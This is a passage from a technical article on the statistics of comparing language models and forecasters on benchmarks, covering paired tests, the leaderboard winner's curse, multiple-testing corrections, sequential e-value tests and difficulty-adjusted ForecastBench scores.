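Wang assumes that both models have the same chance u of solving any given question, and that u varies across questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which has mean p and puts u near 0 or 1 for most questions. Each model's answer variance is the average of u(1 − u), which is p(1 − p)/2. Its question variance is the variance of u, which is also p(1 − p)/2. The difference between the two models' scores has variance p(1 − p), because the question variance cancels when u is the same for both models and the two answer variances add.

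Real models don't have identical chances on every question, so the fit is partly an empirical regularity. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval at a temperature of 0.2, question noise exceeded answer noise, which contradicts the explanation, yet the total stayed close to the predicted level. The rule fails for models that are nearly guessing on multiple-choice tests, where the noise is closer to the unpaired figure, and it overstates the noise for systems that reuse each other's answers. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so evaluators using Brier or log scores still have to calculate the standard error from the score differences.

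### HumanEval with 164 questions

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming exercises. For two models that solve about half of them, Wang gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
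| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The Beta distribution accounts for the pattern. At 50% accuracy, each model has a question variance of 1/8 and an answer variance of 1/8, so an unpaired comparison of single answers has a variance of 4/8 per question. Over 164 questions, the standard error is 5.5 points, and 1.96 times that is 11. Averaging removes the two answer variances and pairing removes the two question variances, so either one halves the total variance. If the models had identical chances on every question, doing both would remove all of it, so the remaining 1 to 2 points reflect real differences in which questions suit which model.

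For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of answers per question as √(R/Q × c), where c is the cost of a new question divided by the cost of one more answer. On their programming problems, R/Q was 0.28 for a single score, so one or two answers per question are enough even when c = 10. For paired differences on MATH500, R/Q is above 4, and with the same c the formula gives at least six answers per question from each model.

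Averaging scores is different from averaging answers. If a model forecasts 0.6 on one run and 0.8 on another, and the event happens, its Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 0.7, has a penalty of 0.09. An evaluator who averages the forecasts before scoring them measures a different and usually better forecaster. In Wang's example, one model is right 60% of the time on every true-or-false question and another is right 61% of the time. Enough repetition makes this gap statistically significant, yet both models would score 100% if each gave its majority answer from many attempts.

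### A single-run lead on 500 tasks

If two agents each attempt 500 tasks once and the leader solves 79%, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or 1.8 points. The lead must therefore be about 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, to be significant. A true lead of that size would be detected only about half the time, and it would have to be about 5 points to be detected 80% of the time.

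Anyone with the results for each task can count the disagreements instead of using the rule. When the gap is small, the standard error is close to √d/N, where d is the number of tasks that only one agent solved and N is the total number of tasks. Using the rule here amounts to assuming that d is about 83. If the agents were variants of one system and disagreed on only 40 tasks, the standard error would be 1.3 points and a lead of 2.5 points would be statistically significant.

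Neither formula accounts for related questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a small mathematics model solve school problems generated from templates, with many variants of each. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from its own template, but 9.2 when ten templates supplied ten variants each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the software project a task comes from explains only about 3% of the variance in outcomes. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. These figures are for one model's score, and a paired comparison of two models would cancel some of the shared difficulty.

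### Run-to-run spread and overlapping intervals

Some researchers run a benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the total scores as the error. This leaves out question noise, the variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers, where one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. The standard deviation across runs is zero for both, so the second model's lead looks certain, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

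*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a study of how models reason, runs each benchmark eight times. It reports standard deviations below 5 points on the AIME mathematics contests and smaller ones on the other benchmarks, and calls its results statistically reliable because the gains are much larger than these deviations. The gains may well be real, but repeating the same few contest problems can't show whether the gains would appear on other problems. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, the same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, but every round used the same tasks, so this consistency can't show whether the ranking would hold on other tasks.

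Ignoring question noise becomes more misleading as an evaluator averages more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs for the Devstral-2 model, which solved 63.5% of the tasks with a simple set of tools. Suppose two agents like this had ten-run averages one point apart. Counting only answer noise, the standard error of the gap is 1.1 × √(2/10), or 0.5 points, and the gap looks significant. But the rule of thumb gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single-run comparison, and answer noise alone would give only 1.6. Since variances add, question noise contributes a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the gap and doesn't shrink with more runs.

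Run-to-run spread is the right measure when only the tasks tested matter. *DeltaSelect* (2026) uses it to compare a coding agent with a modified version on a fixed selection of tasks, and restricts its score to that purpose. Even then, the standard deviation of the total scores from a few runs is a poor estimate. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the answers to each question across runs, averaging these variances and dividing by the number of questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 1/500 that of the estimate based on the five totals.

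Pooling repeated answers as if each were to a new question can make an uncertainty interval too narrow or too wide. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval from 495 pooled answers to 99 problems was about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on those 99. Pooling is tempting because many current benchmarks are short and evaluators repeat them. Artificial Analysis runs 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each and 40 physics problems from CritPt five times each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The 200 CritPt attempts provide much less information than attempts at 200 different problems would.

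The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real difference because two separate confidence intervals overlap, as those of the two GPT-5.1 bots did. For the two agents with 500 tasks, each interval extends about 3.6 points on either side of the score, so the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 7.1 points, twice the gap that the paired test requires. Where the rule of thumb applies, a better quick check is whether one model's score lies outside the other's interval.

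### Benchmarks with few questions

All these calculations use the normal distribution, which describes averages well when there are many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) Here are 95% intervals for a model that gets 15 or 14 questions right on a 15-question contest:

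| Method | 15 of 15 correct | 14 of 15 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 81% to 106% |
| Wilson interval | 80% to 100% | 70% to 99% |
| Bayesian interval | 79% to 99.8% | 70% to 98% |

When a model answers all 15 questions correctly, the normal interval has zero width, because the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/15) = 0. With one mistake, the interval extends to an impossible 106%. Bootstrapping also gives zero width for the perfect result, since every resample of 15 correct answers is also perfect.

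The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard error from each candidate accuracy θ instead of from the observed score. It contains every θ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/N). The Bayesian interval first treats all accuracies as equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the updated distribution of the accuracy is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval covers its middle 95%. Both methods assume one answer per question, so neither suits data that pools repeated answers to the same question.

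Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose model A gets 14 of the 15 questions right and model B gets 10, all of which A also solved. The average difference is 27 points with a standard error of 12. The ratio of the two is 2.3, which is significant even by the stricter threshold of the t distribution. But the models disagreed on only four questions. If each disagreement were a coin flip, one model or the other would win all four an eighth of the time, so an exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both accuracies, the correlation between them, and the probability that A is better than B.

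Their evidence comes from simulations with known accuracies. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

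This matters more on small benchmarks. With 100 questions, widening the interval by about 10% would roughly make up the shortfall, which is a small correction compared with the errors from ignoring shared templates or question noise. With 15 or 20 questions, the normal approximation can make four disagreements statistically significant.

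## Ranking many models and checking repeatedly

The tests so far compare two systems chosen before the results were known. On a leaderboard, the scores determine which model gets attention. This selection makes the leader's score too high on average, even when each model's score is unbiased.

### Ten equally good models

Suppose ten models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, attempt the same 500 tasks once. Each score has a standard error of 1.94 points. If the scores were independent, the highest would exceed 75% by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or 3 points. But an easier or harder set of tasks raises or lowers all the scores together without changing their order. Wang's rule of thumb implies that half of each score's variance is shared in this way, which reduces the expected excess to 3 × √0.5, or 2.1 points.

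The leaderboard would then typically show the first model at about 77.1% and the last at about 72.9%. This gap of 4.2 points exceeds the 3.8 points needed for significance in a paired test. Anyone who tested the first and last models as an ordinary pair would therefore find a significant difference more often than not, even though all ten models are equally good.

Economists call this overstatement the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, extend the idea to every position on a leaderboard ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art"). They define the bias at position k as

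b(k) = E[observed score of the model at position k − true score of that model]

The expectation is over repeated draws of the benchmark's tasks, and a different model may occupy position k each time. Within a group of equally good models, the bias is approximately

b(k) ≈ δₖ/√N

where N is the number of tasks and δₖ is the average size of the k-th largest error when the errors have the spread and correlations of single-task results. In the example δ₁ is about 47 points, and 47/√500 gives 2.1. The bias is positive near the top of the group and negative near the bottom. Halving it takes four times as many tasks.

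The winner's curse is worst when the leading models are close in accuracy. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winner's score was on average 1.2 points above its true accuracy, and the weaker model won 43% of the time. With a true gap of 10 points, the bias was less than 0.01 points. Keeping the tasks secret does not remove the bias, because it comes from luck with the tasks rather than leaked answers.

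### The SWE-bench audit

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by resampling. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and keep every model's result on each of them.
2. Rank the models on these tasks.
3. For each position, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the resample.
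4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess at each position.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks contain more luck than scores on 500.

The result is the amount to subtract from the published score at that position.

The resample size of 268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks, but it treats the observed scores as the true ones. If two equally good models happened to finish two points apart, the ordinary bootstrap would build that gap into every resample and underestimate how easily the models could swap places. Drawing fewer tasks increases the noise while the gap stays the same, so models with close scores swap places more often. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap reduced this error to 0.46 points, and the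 smaller resamples reduced it to 0.21.

The same resamples show how often each model finishes in each position. A model's rank interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its positions, so it covers at least 80% of them. To form tiers, the researchers go down the leaderboard and keep adding models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one position.

They applied this to 14 benchmarks from five families. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, several models shared the leading tier. These five include the extremes:

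| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

In February 2026, two coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 shared first place on SWE-bench Verified. They ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed agent ranked first in 26.4%. Both leaders' rank intervals ran from first to sixth. The correction of 0.90 points lowers their scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

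The record score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated inflation of the leaders' scores in the 2026 snapshot. That comparison is rough, since earlier record holders faced fewer competitors and may have had less inflated scores. By the rule of thumb for a paired test, when scores are near 79%, a lead has to be about 3.6 points to be significant. Most of these records were therefore weak evidence that the new leader was better than the old one. This doesn't apply to the rise over the whole year, because many small increases can add up to a large difference.

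The researchers also checked the correction on held-out tasks. They split each benchmark in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points on the half used for ranking, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. Both figures are larger than they would be for the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4.

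The correction removes systematic error but leaves most of the random error. In the simulation, the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The method also overcorrects when one model is clearly ahead. With two models 10 points apart, it subtracted 0.18 points although there was almost no systematic error to remove. Because it reuses each model's recorded results, it also can't account for answer noise, leaked tasks or developers who submit only their best runs.

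The size of the leading tier depends on choices that a reader might not notice. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 models share first place with 80% intervals, and the number rises to 15, 24 and 29 with 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. When the researchers let all the tasks from one software repository vary together, the number sharing first place fell to four, while the correction for first place barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.16 points. (The 0.90 in the table is an average over the two tied positions.) The four is not directly comparable with the 13, because this clustered version uses the noise of all 500 tasks and the standard version uses the noise of 268, which is 1.37 times as large and makes the rank intervals wider. Xu and colleagues treat the clustered version as a stress test because there are only 12 repositories.

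### How often the best forecaster wins

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments in which the leader was usually not the best contestant. An inflated score matters more if the leading model is often not the best one.

Each tournament had 300 contestants and 100 questions with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. On each question, a contestant with error σ forecast either σ above or σ below the true probability, chosen at random. The contestants' errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, and the contestant with the lowest total Brier penalty won. In head-to-head comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually scored better. For example, a contestant with an error of 0.10 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78% of tournaments. Yet the overall winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

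An identity in MacKay (2025), *Who has the best probabilities?*, helps to explain this. If an event has true probability q, a forecaster says p and the outcome is y, the Brier penalty is

(p − y)² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)² − (2p − 1)(y − q)

The first two terms are the expected penalty, as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. The third is luck, which averages zero but depends on the forecast, so two contestants who give the same forecasts have the same luck. The most accurate contestants all forecast close to the true probabilities, so they have almost the same luck and finish with almost identical scores. The less accurate ones err in different directions, and with hundreds of them, some will happen to err towards the actual outcomes on most questions.

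Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 each time and scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects to score 26, with a standard deviation of 1. (Aldous prints 0.98, but the stated assumptions give 1.) That contestant beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time, by being on the correct side of 0.5 on more than 55 questions. A hundred such contestants would almost certainly include several who beat the perfect forecaster. The expected penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the standard deviation due to luck grows only with its square root, so the perfect forecaster's expected lead over one such contestant reaches two standard deviations after 400 questions.

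The paradox weakens when no contestant is very accurate. When contestants' errors ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.15 to 0.45, better contestants were more likely to win, although the winners were still spread widely.

Aldous also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which is unrealistic for people who read the same news. When contestants share errors, there are fewer independent chances for one of them to win by luck. This applies even more to leaderboards with many entries built on the same model, like the two leading SWE-bench agents. The simulations therefore show what can happen in a large field, but not how often it happens on a particular leaderboard.

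Good results on new questions are better evidence of skill than one win. Aldous quotes a study of superforecasters in which organizers put each year's top performers into elite teams. If their success had been mostly luck, their accuracy should have fallen towards the average, but it stayed high two years in a row.

### Correcting for many tests

The 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified allow 14,878 pairwise comparisons. If all the entries were equally good, about 744 of these comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. At the same level, chance alone would produce about 26 significant results in 527 tests of forecasts against market prices.

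One remedy is to limit the probability of making any false claim. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's procedure is less strict but gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit.

With hundreds of tests, avoiding even one false claim can mean missing most of the real differences. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser standard, which limits the false discovery rate (the expected share of false results among those declared significant) to at most 5%. Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. It then finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and the results with the k smallest p-values count as significant.

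Here are invented p-values for ten models, each tested against the base rate:

| Model | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0056 |
| C | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.0063 |
| D | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0071 |
| E | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.0083 |
| F | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |
| G | 0.13 | 0.035 | 0.0125 |
| H | 0.28 | 0.040 | 0.0167 |
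| I | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.0250 |
| J | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, six models beat the base rate. Holm's procedure stops at model C, so only A and B count as beating the base rate. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, A to E count. Model C's p-value is above its limit, but C still counts because the p-value for E, further down the list, is within its limit.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of results that are false. If none of the ten models were better than the base rate, about 10 × 0.022 = 0.22 of them would have a p-value of 0.022 or less. Five models do, so the estimated false share is 0.22/5, or 4.4%. Including model F would raise it to 0.41/6, or 6.8%.

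The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or under some forms of positive dependence. Models that answer the same questions usually have positively related results, but this doesn't prove they have one of the required forms of dependence. A version that is valid under any dependence divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests, and only model A would pass with these lower limits.

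### Possible winners and possible positions

The model confidence set, unlike a list of significant differences, shows which models could be the best. The economists Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published the method in 2011. It starts with all the models and tests whether their expected scores are equal. For each model, it divides the gap between the model's score and the group average by the gap's standard error, then uses a bootstrap to find how large the worst ratio could be by luck. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest again. It stops at the first test that doesn't reject equality.

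With a large enough sample, the remaining set contains the best model, or all the models tied for best, at least 95% of the time. In the example of ten equally good models, all ten would remain in the set for about 95% of leaderboards, even though an ordinary test would usually find a significant difference between first and last place. As with a large p-value, a large set doesn't show that the models are equally good.

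The model confidence set doesn't estimate each model's rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use pairwise tests to build a rank interval for every model. They compare each model with all the others, apply Holm's procedure and count the significant results. Among 15 models, if 3 are significantly better than a given model and 8 are significantly worse, its interval runs from fourth to seventh. For any one model, the interval contains the true rank at least 95% of the time.

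This guarantee requires larger leads on a long leaderboard. With 173 entries, Holm's procedure counts no model as better or worse unless at least one p-value is below 0.025/172, or about 0.00015. By the rule of thumb, that takes a lead of about 6.6 points near the top of SWE-bench Verified. The required lead shrinks as the procedure works through the clearly weaker entries, but it stays well above the 3.6 points needed for a single planned comparison.

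Ordinary bootstrap intervals are less reliable than intervals based on tests: in Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, they contained the true ranks about 66% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98%. The smaller resamples in the SWE-bench audit reduce the problem with ties. Xu and colleagues prove that their tiers become correct as the number of tasks grows, if the models fall into groups with equal true scores. They don't claim that 80% intervals contain the true rank 80% of the time.

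| Method | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | List of significant differences | On average, at most 5% of the list is false |
| Model confidence set | Models that could be the best | Contains the best model at least 95% of the time in large samples |
| Rank intervals from tests | Possible positions for each model | Contains a given model's true rank at least 95% of the time |
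| Rank intervals from smaller resamples | Possible positions, and tiers | Tiers become correct as the benchmark grows |

All four methods depend on what counts as one observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 57 subjects with 100 questions each and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as separate observations, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, many of the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses, but only the second supports claims about new subjects.

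A margin can keep trivial differences from counting, as in an equivalence test. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest treating a model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than, for example, 2 percentage points.

### Leaderboards that update every night

A 5% significance test has a 5% false-positive rate if the evaluator chooses the number of questions in advance and tests once. On a forecasting leaderboard that adds newly resolved questions every night, anyone can check each morning and announce a winner on the first day the p-value falls below 0.05. Each check is another chance for a false positive. If two equally good forecasters competed indefinitely and someone kept running the ordinary test, one of them would eventually appear significantly better.

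Checking results even a few times can produce too many false positives. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters on 600 questions. When they tested for a difference after 150, 300, 450 and 600 questions, a 5% t-test found a significant one 12% of the time, and the rate reached 15% in other simulations. Researchers can make the same mistake without a public leaderboard if they try a method on a small part of the data and continue only if the results look promising.

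Henzi and Ziegel replace the p-value with an e-value, which is like the money a bettor holds after a series of bets. The evaluator starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the established forecaster is at least as good as the challenger. If the hypothesis is true, the bets do not make money on average, however the evaluator chooses them. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The evaluator can therefore check the results every night, stop whenever the total reaches 20, and still have a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

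Each question multiplies the money by

E = 1 + λ × (established forecaster's penalty − challenger's penalty) / M

where M is the established forecaster's advantage if the outcome goes its way, and λ is the fraction of the money staked. Suppose the established forecaster says 0.6, the challenger says 0.8 and λ is one third. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.04. If it does not, they are 0.36 and 0.64, so M is 0.28. The money is multiplied by 1.14 in the first case and by 0.67 in the second. At a true probability of 0.7 the two forecasts are equally good, and the average multiplier is exactly 1.

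If the true probability is 0.8, the challenger is right and the money tends to grow. It has about an 80% chance of reaching 20 within 170 such questions. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed sample would need only about 100 questions for the same chance of success. The sequential test therefore has less power for a given number of questions, although half of the sequential comparisons would finish within about 95. The example also uses the best possible stake. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the true probability and has to choose λ before each outcome, which usually makes the test slower.

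An e-value can give much weaker evidence than a conventional test, as Henzi and Ziegel's comparison of rain forecasts shows. For forecasts five days ahead at Brussels airport, a Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.0002 in favour of one statistical method over another. The e-value was 17, which corresponds to a p-value of at most 1/17, or 0.06. Part of the difference came from the five-day delay, because the evaluator has to place new bets before the earlier ones are settled. To keep the result valid, Henzi and Ziegel split the forecasts into five interleaved series, multiply the e-values within each and average the five products. Forecasting tournaments with questions that stay open for months have the same difficulty.

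When questions resolve together, such as a hundred questions about one election, the evaluator can average their e-values and multiply the money once by that average, which is itself an e-value. The evaluator can't treat the questions as successive bets, because all the outcomes arrive at once.

The null hypothesis in this test is that the established forecaster is at least as good on every question, so rejecting it shows only that the challenger was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a challenger that is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on other days. They instead test which forecaster has been better on average so far, and estimate the difference with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each question. There is a 95% probability that every interval contains the true average difference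 up to that point. The method works even if the forecasters improve or the questions change, provided the scores are bounded. The Brier score is bounded, but the log score needs a limit on extreme forecasts or an approximate method.

Choe and Ramdas applied this to 25,165 American baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The sequence showed that the odds had the better average Brier score from about the 10,000th game onwards. Checking it after every game would not have invalidated that conclusion.

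Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. Choe and Ramdas give a formula for normally distributed differences with a known spread. Even at the sample size for which the evaluator has optimized the formula, the interval extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many questions. For FutureEval's spring season, the margin of 3.6 points would become about 5.5. A tournament with a fixed end date and one planned test doesn't need the wider interval.

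A nightly leaderboard with many models has both problems, since people select the leader from a large field and check the results repeatedly. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) combines the two remedies. It uses the e-values of Choe and Ramdas to update the set of possible winners as new results arrive, and applies the method to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

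## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A paired test needs questions that both forecasters answered, and some comparisons have none. Superforecasters made their forecasts for the ForecastBench benchmark in July 2024. A model trained in 2026 can't fairly answer the same questions, because it may have read about the outcomes. Evaluators can try to hide later information from the model, but leaks are hard to rule out. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent evaluations, lists a system that scored 0.108 on ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, slightly better than the superforecaster median of 0.111. The reviewers don't accept such results as conclusive evidence that any bot equals a superforecaster.

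Average Brier scores are not comparable across question sets with different base rates, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Two equally uninformed forecasters can score 0.2 apart if one answers coin-flip questions and the other answers questions about rare events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) attributes 62% of the variance in forecasting performance to question difficulty.

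### Separating skill from difficulty

Evaluators who can't pair two forecasters can instead estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from the penalties. The usual model is

penalty = forecaster effect + question effect + error

Better forecasters have lower effects and harder questions have higher ones. The evaluator chooses the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects model.

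Here are invented Brier penalties for a human panel that answered questions 1 and 2, a new model that answered 3 and 4, and an older model that answered all four:

| Question | Human panel | Older model | New model | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.49 | – | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | – | 0.260 |
| 3 | – | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 4 | – | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Raw average | 0.260 | 0.198 | 0.065 | |
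| Adjusted average | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 | |

Only differences between forecasters matter, so the evaluator can set the older model's effect to zero. The panel's penalties are 0.13 and 0.09 lower than the older model's, so its effect is −0.11. The new model's penalties are 0.05 and 0.03 higher, so its effect is 0.04. The evaluator then finds the difficulty of question 1 by subtracting each forecaster's effect from its penalty and averaging the results, which gives (0.36 + 0.11 + 0.49)/2 = 0.48. Subtracting the difficulties from the penalties gives the adjusted averages.

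The new model has the best raw average and the panel has the worst. Adjusting for question difficulty reverses the ranking, because the new model had much easier questions and still did worse on them than the older model.

The panel and the new model share no questions, so they can be compared only through the older model, which answered questions from both halves. Without it, nobody could tell a difference in skill from a difference in question difficulty. An indirect comparison is also less precise than a direct one. If each step uses n questions and the score differences are independent and equally variable, the variances of the two steps add, so the standard error is √2 times that of a direct comparison on n questions. With four steps, it is twice that of a direct comparison. Real benchmarks have many parallel chains, which recovers some of the precision.

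*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, which subtracts the average penalty of all the systems that answered a question. This works well when nearly the same systems answer every question. In the example, the adjustment keeps the correct order but shrinks the older model's lead over the new one from 0.04 to 0.0025, because it compares the older model with a strong panel on two questions and with a weak model on the other two.

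### When difficulty affects forecasters unequally

The fixed effects model assumes that a hard question raises every forecaster's expected penalty by the same amount. This can't be exactly true, because in the example the model predicts a penalty of 0.005 − 0.11 = −0.105 for the panel on question 4, and a Brier penalty can't be negative. The panel's lead of 0.11 comes from hard questions, where the older model's penalties were large enough to allow a lead of that size. If the panel's penalties were always 30% lower than the older model's, its lead on the two easy questions would be less than 0.01.

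Murphy's results show how much an indirect comparison can depend on the forecaster in the middle. They use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 50. Murphy tested several systems on two sets of ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025:

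| System | October set | November set |
|---|---|---|
| BLF (Murphy's system) | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Market prices and base rates | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | – |
| Foresight-32B | – | 69.3 |

Grok and Foresight answered different question sets, and Grok's raw lead is 1.2 points. BLF did 3 points better on Foresight's set, from November, which suggests that Foresight had the easier questions and that Grok's true lead is 4.2 points. But Cassi did slightly worse in November, and adjusting by its scores gives Grok a lead of only 1.0. Adjusting by the baseline of market prices and base rates gives 3.0. Some of this disagreement is luck, and some may come from questions that suited one system better than another. A fixed effects model would average over all three comparisons, which reduces the effect of luck but still assumes that the difference in difficulty between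 the sets is the same for every system.

Where the question sets overlap, Murphy uses paired tests instead. BLF's average over both sets is 2.8 points higher than Grok's score, but the gap is 1.4 points, with a p-value of 0.51, on the October questions that both answered.

### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

The original comparison in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) needed no adjustment because superforecasters, members of the public and language models all received the same 200 questions. The superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). The Forecasting Research Institute has since added new questions every two weeks but has not published another round of superforecasts.

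In October 2025 the institute switched to difficulty-adjusted scores. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the new design. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, and the two halves have equal weight in the overall score. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, for example whether the Philippines will have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. These questions can resolve on up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

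For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty with the two-way fixed effects model. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the difficulty, so a negative score on a market question means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. If the price was 0.7 and the event happened, a forecaster who said 0.8 has an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.09, or −0.05. If the event did not happen, the same forecaster's adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.49, or 0.15.

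The market has a price for every market question, so we can compare the superforecasters with the market and then the market with any later model. On dataset questions, the comparison depends on a chain of other models, some of which answered the 2024 questions and some of which answered later ones. These chains grow with time, partly because the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training cutoff. Longer chains add noise, and small violations of the equal-difficulty assumption can add up.

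New entries wait 50 days before they join the main "tournament" leaderboard, so that enough of their questions can resolve. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent recalculation of the market scores, reports the institute's stability analysis, which found that even then only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there. Until they qualify, entries appear on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* recounts that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen back below by mid-April.

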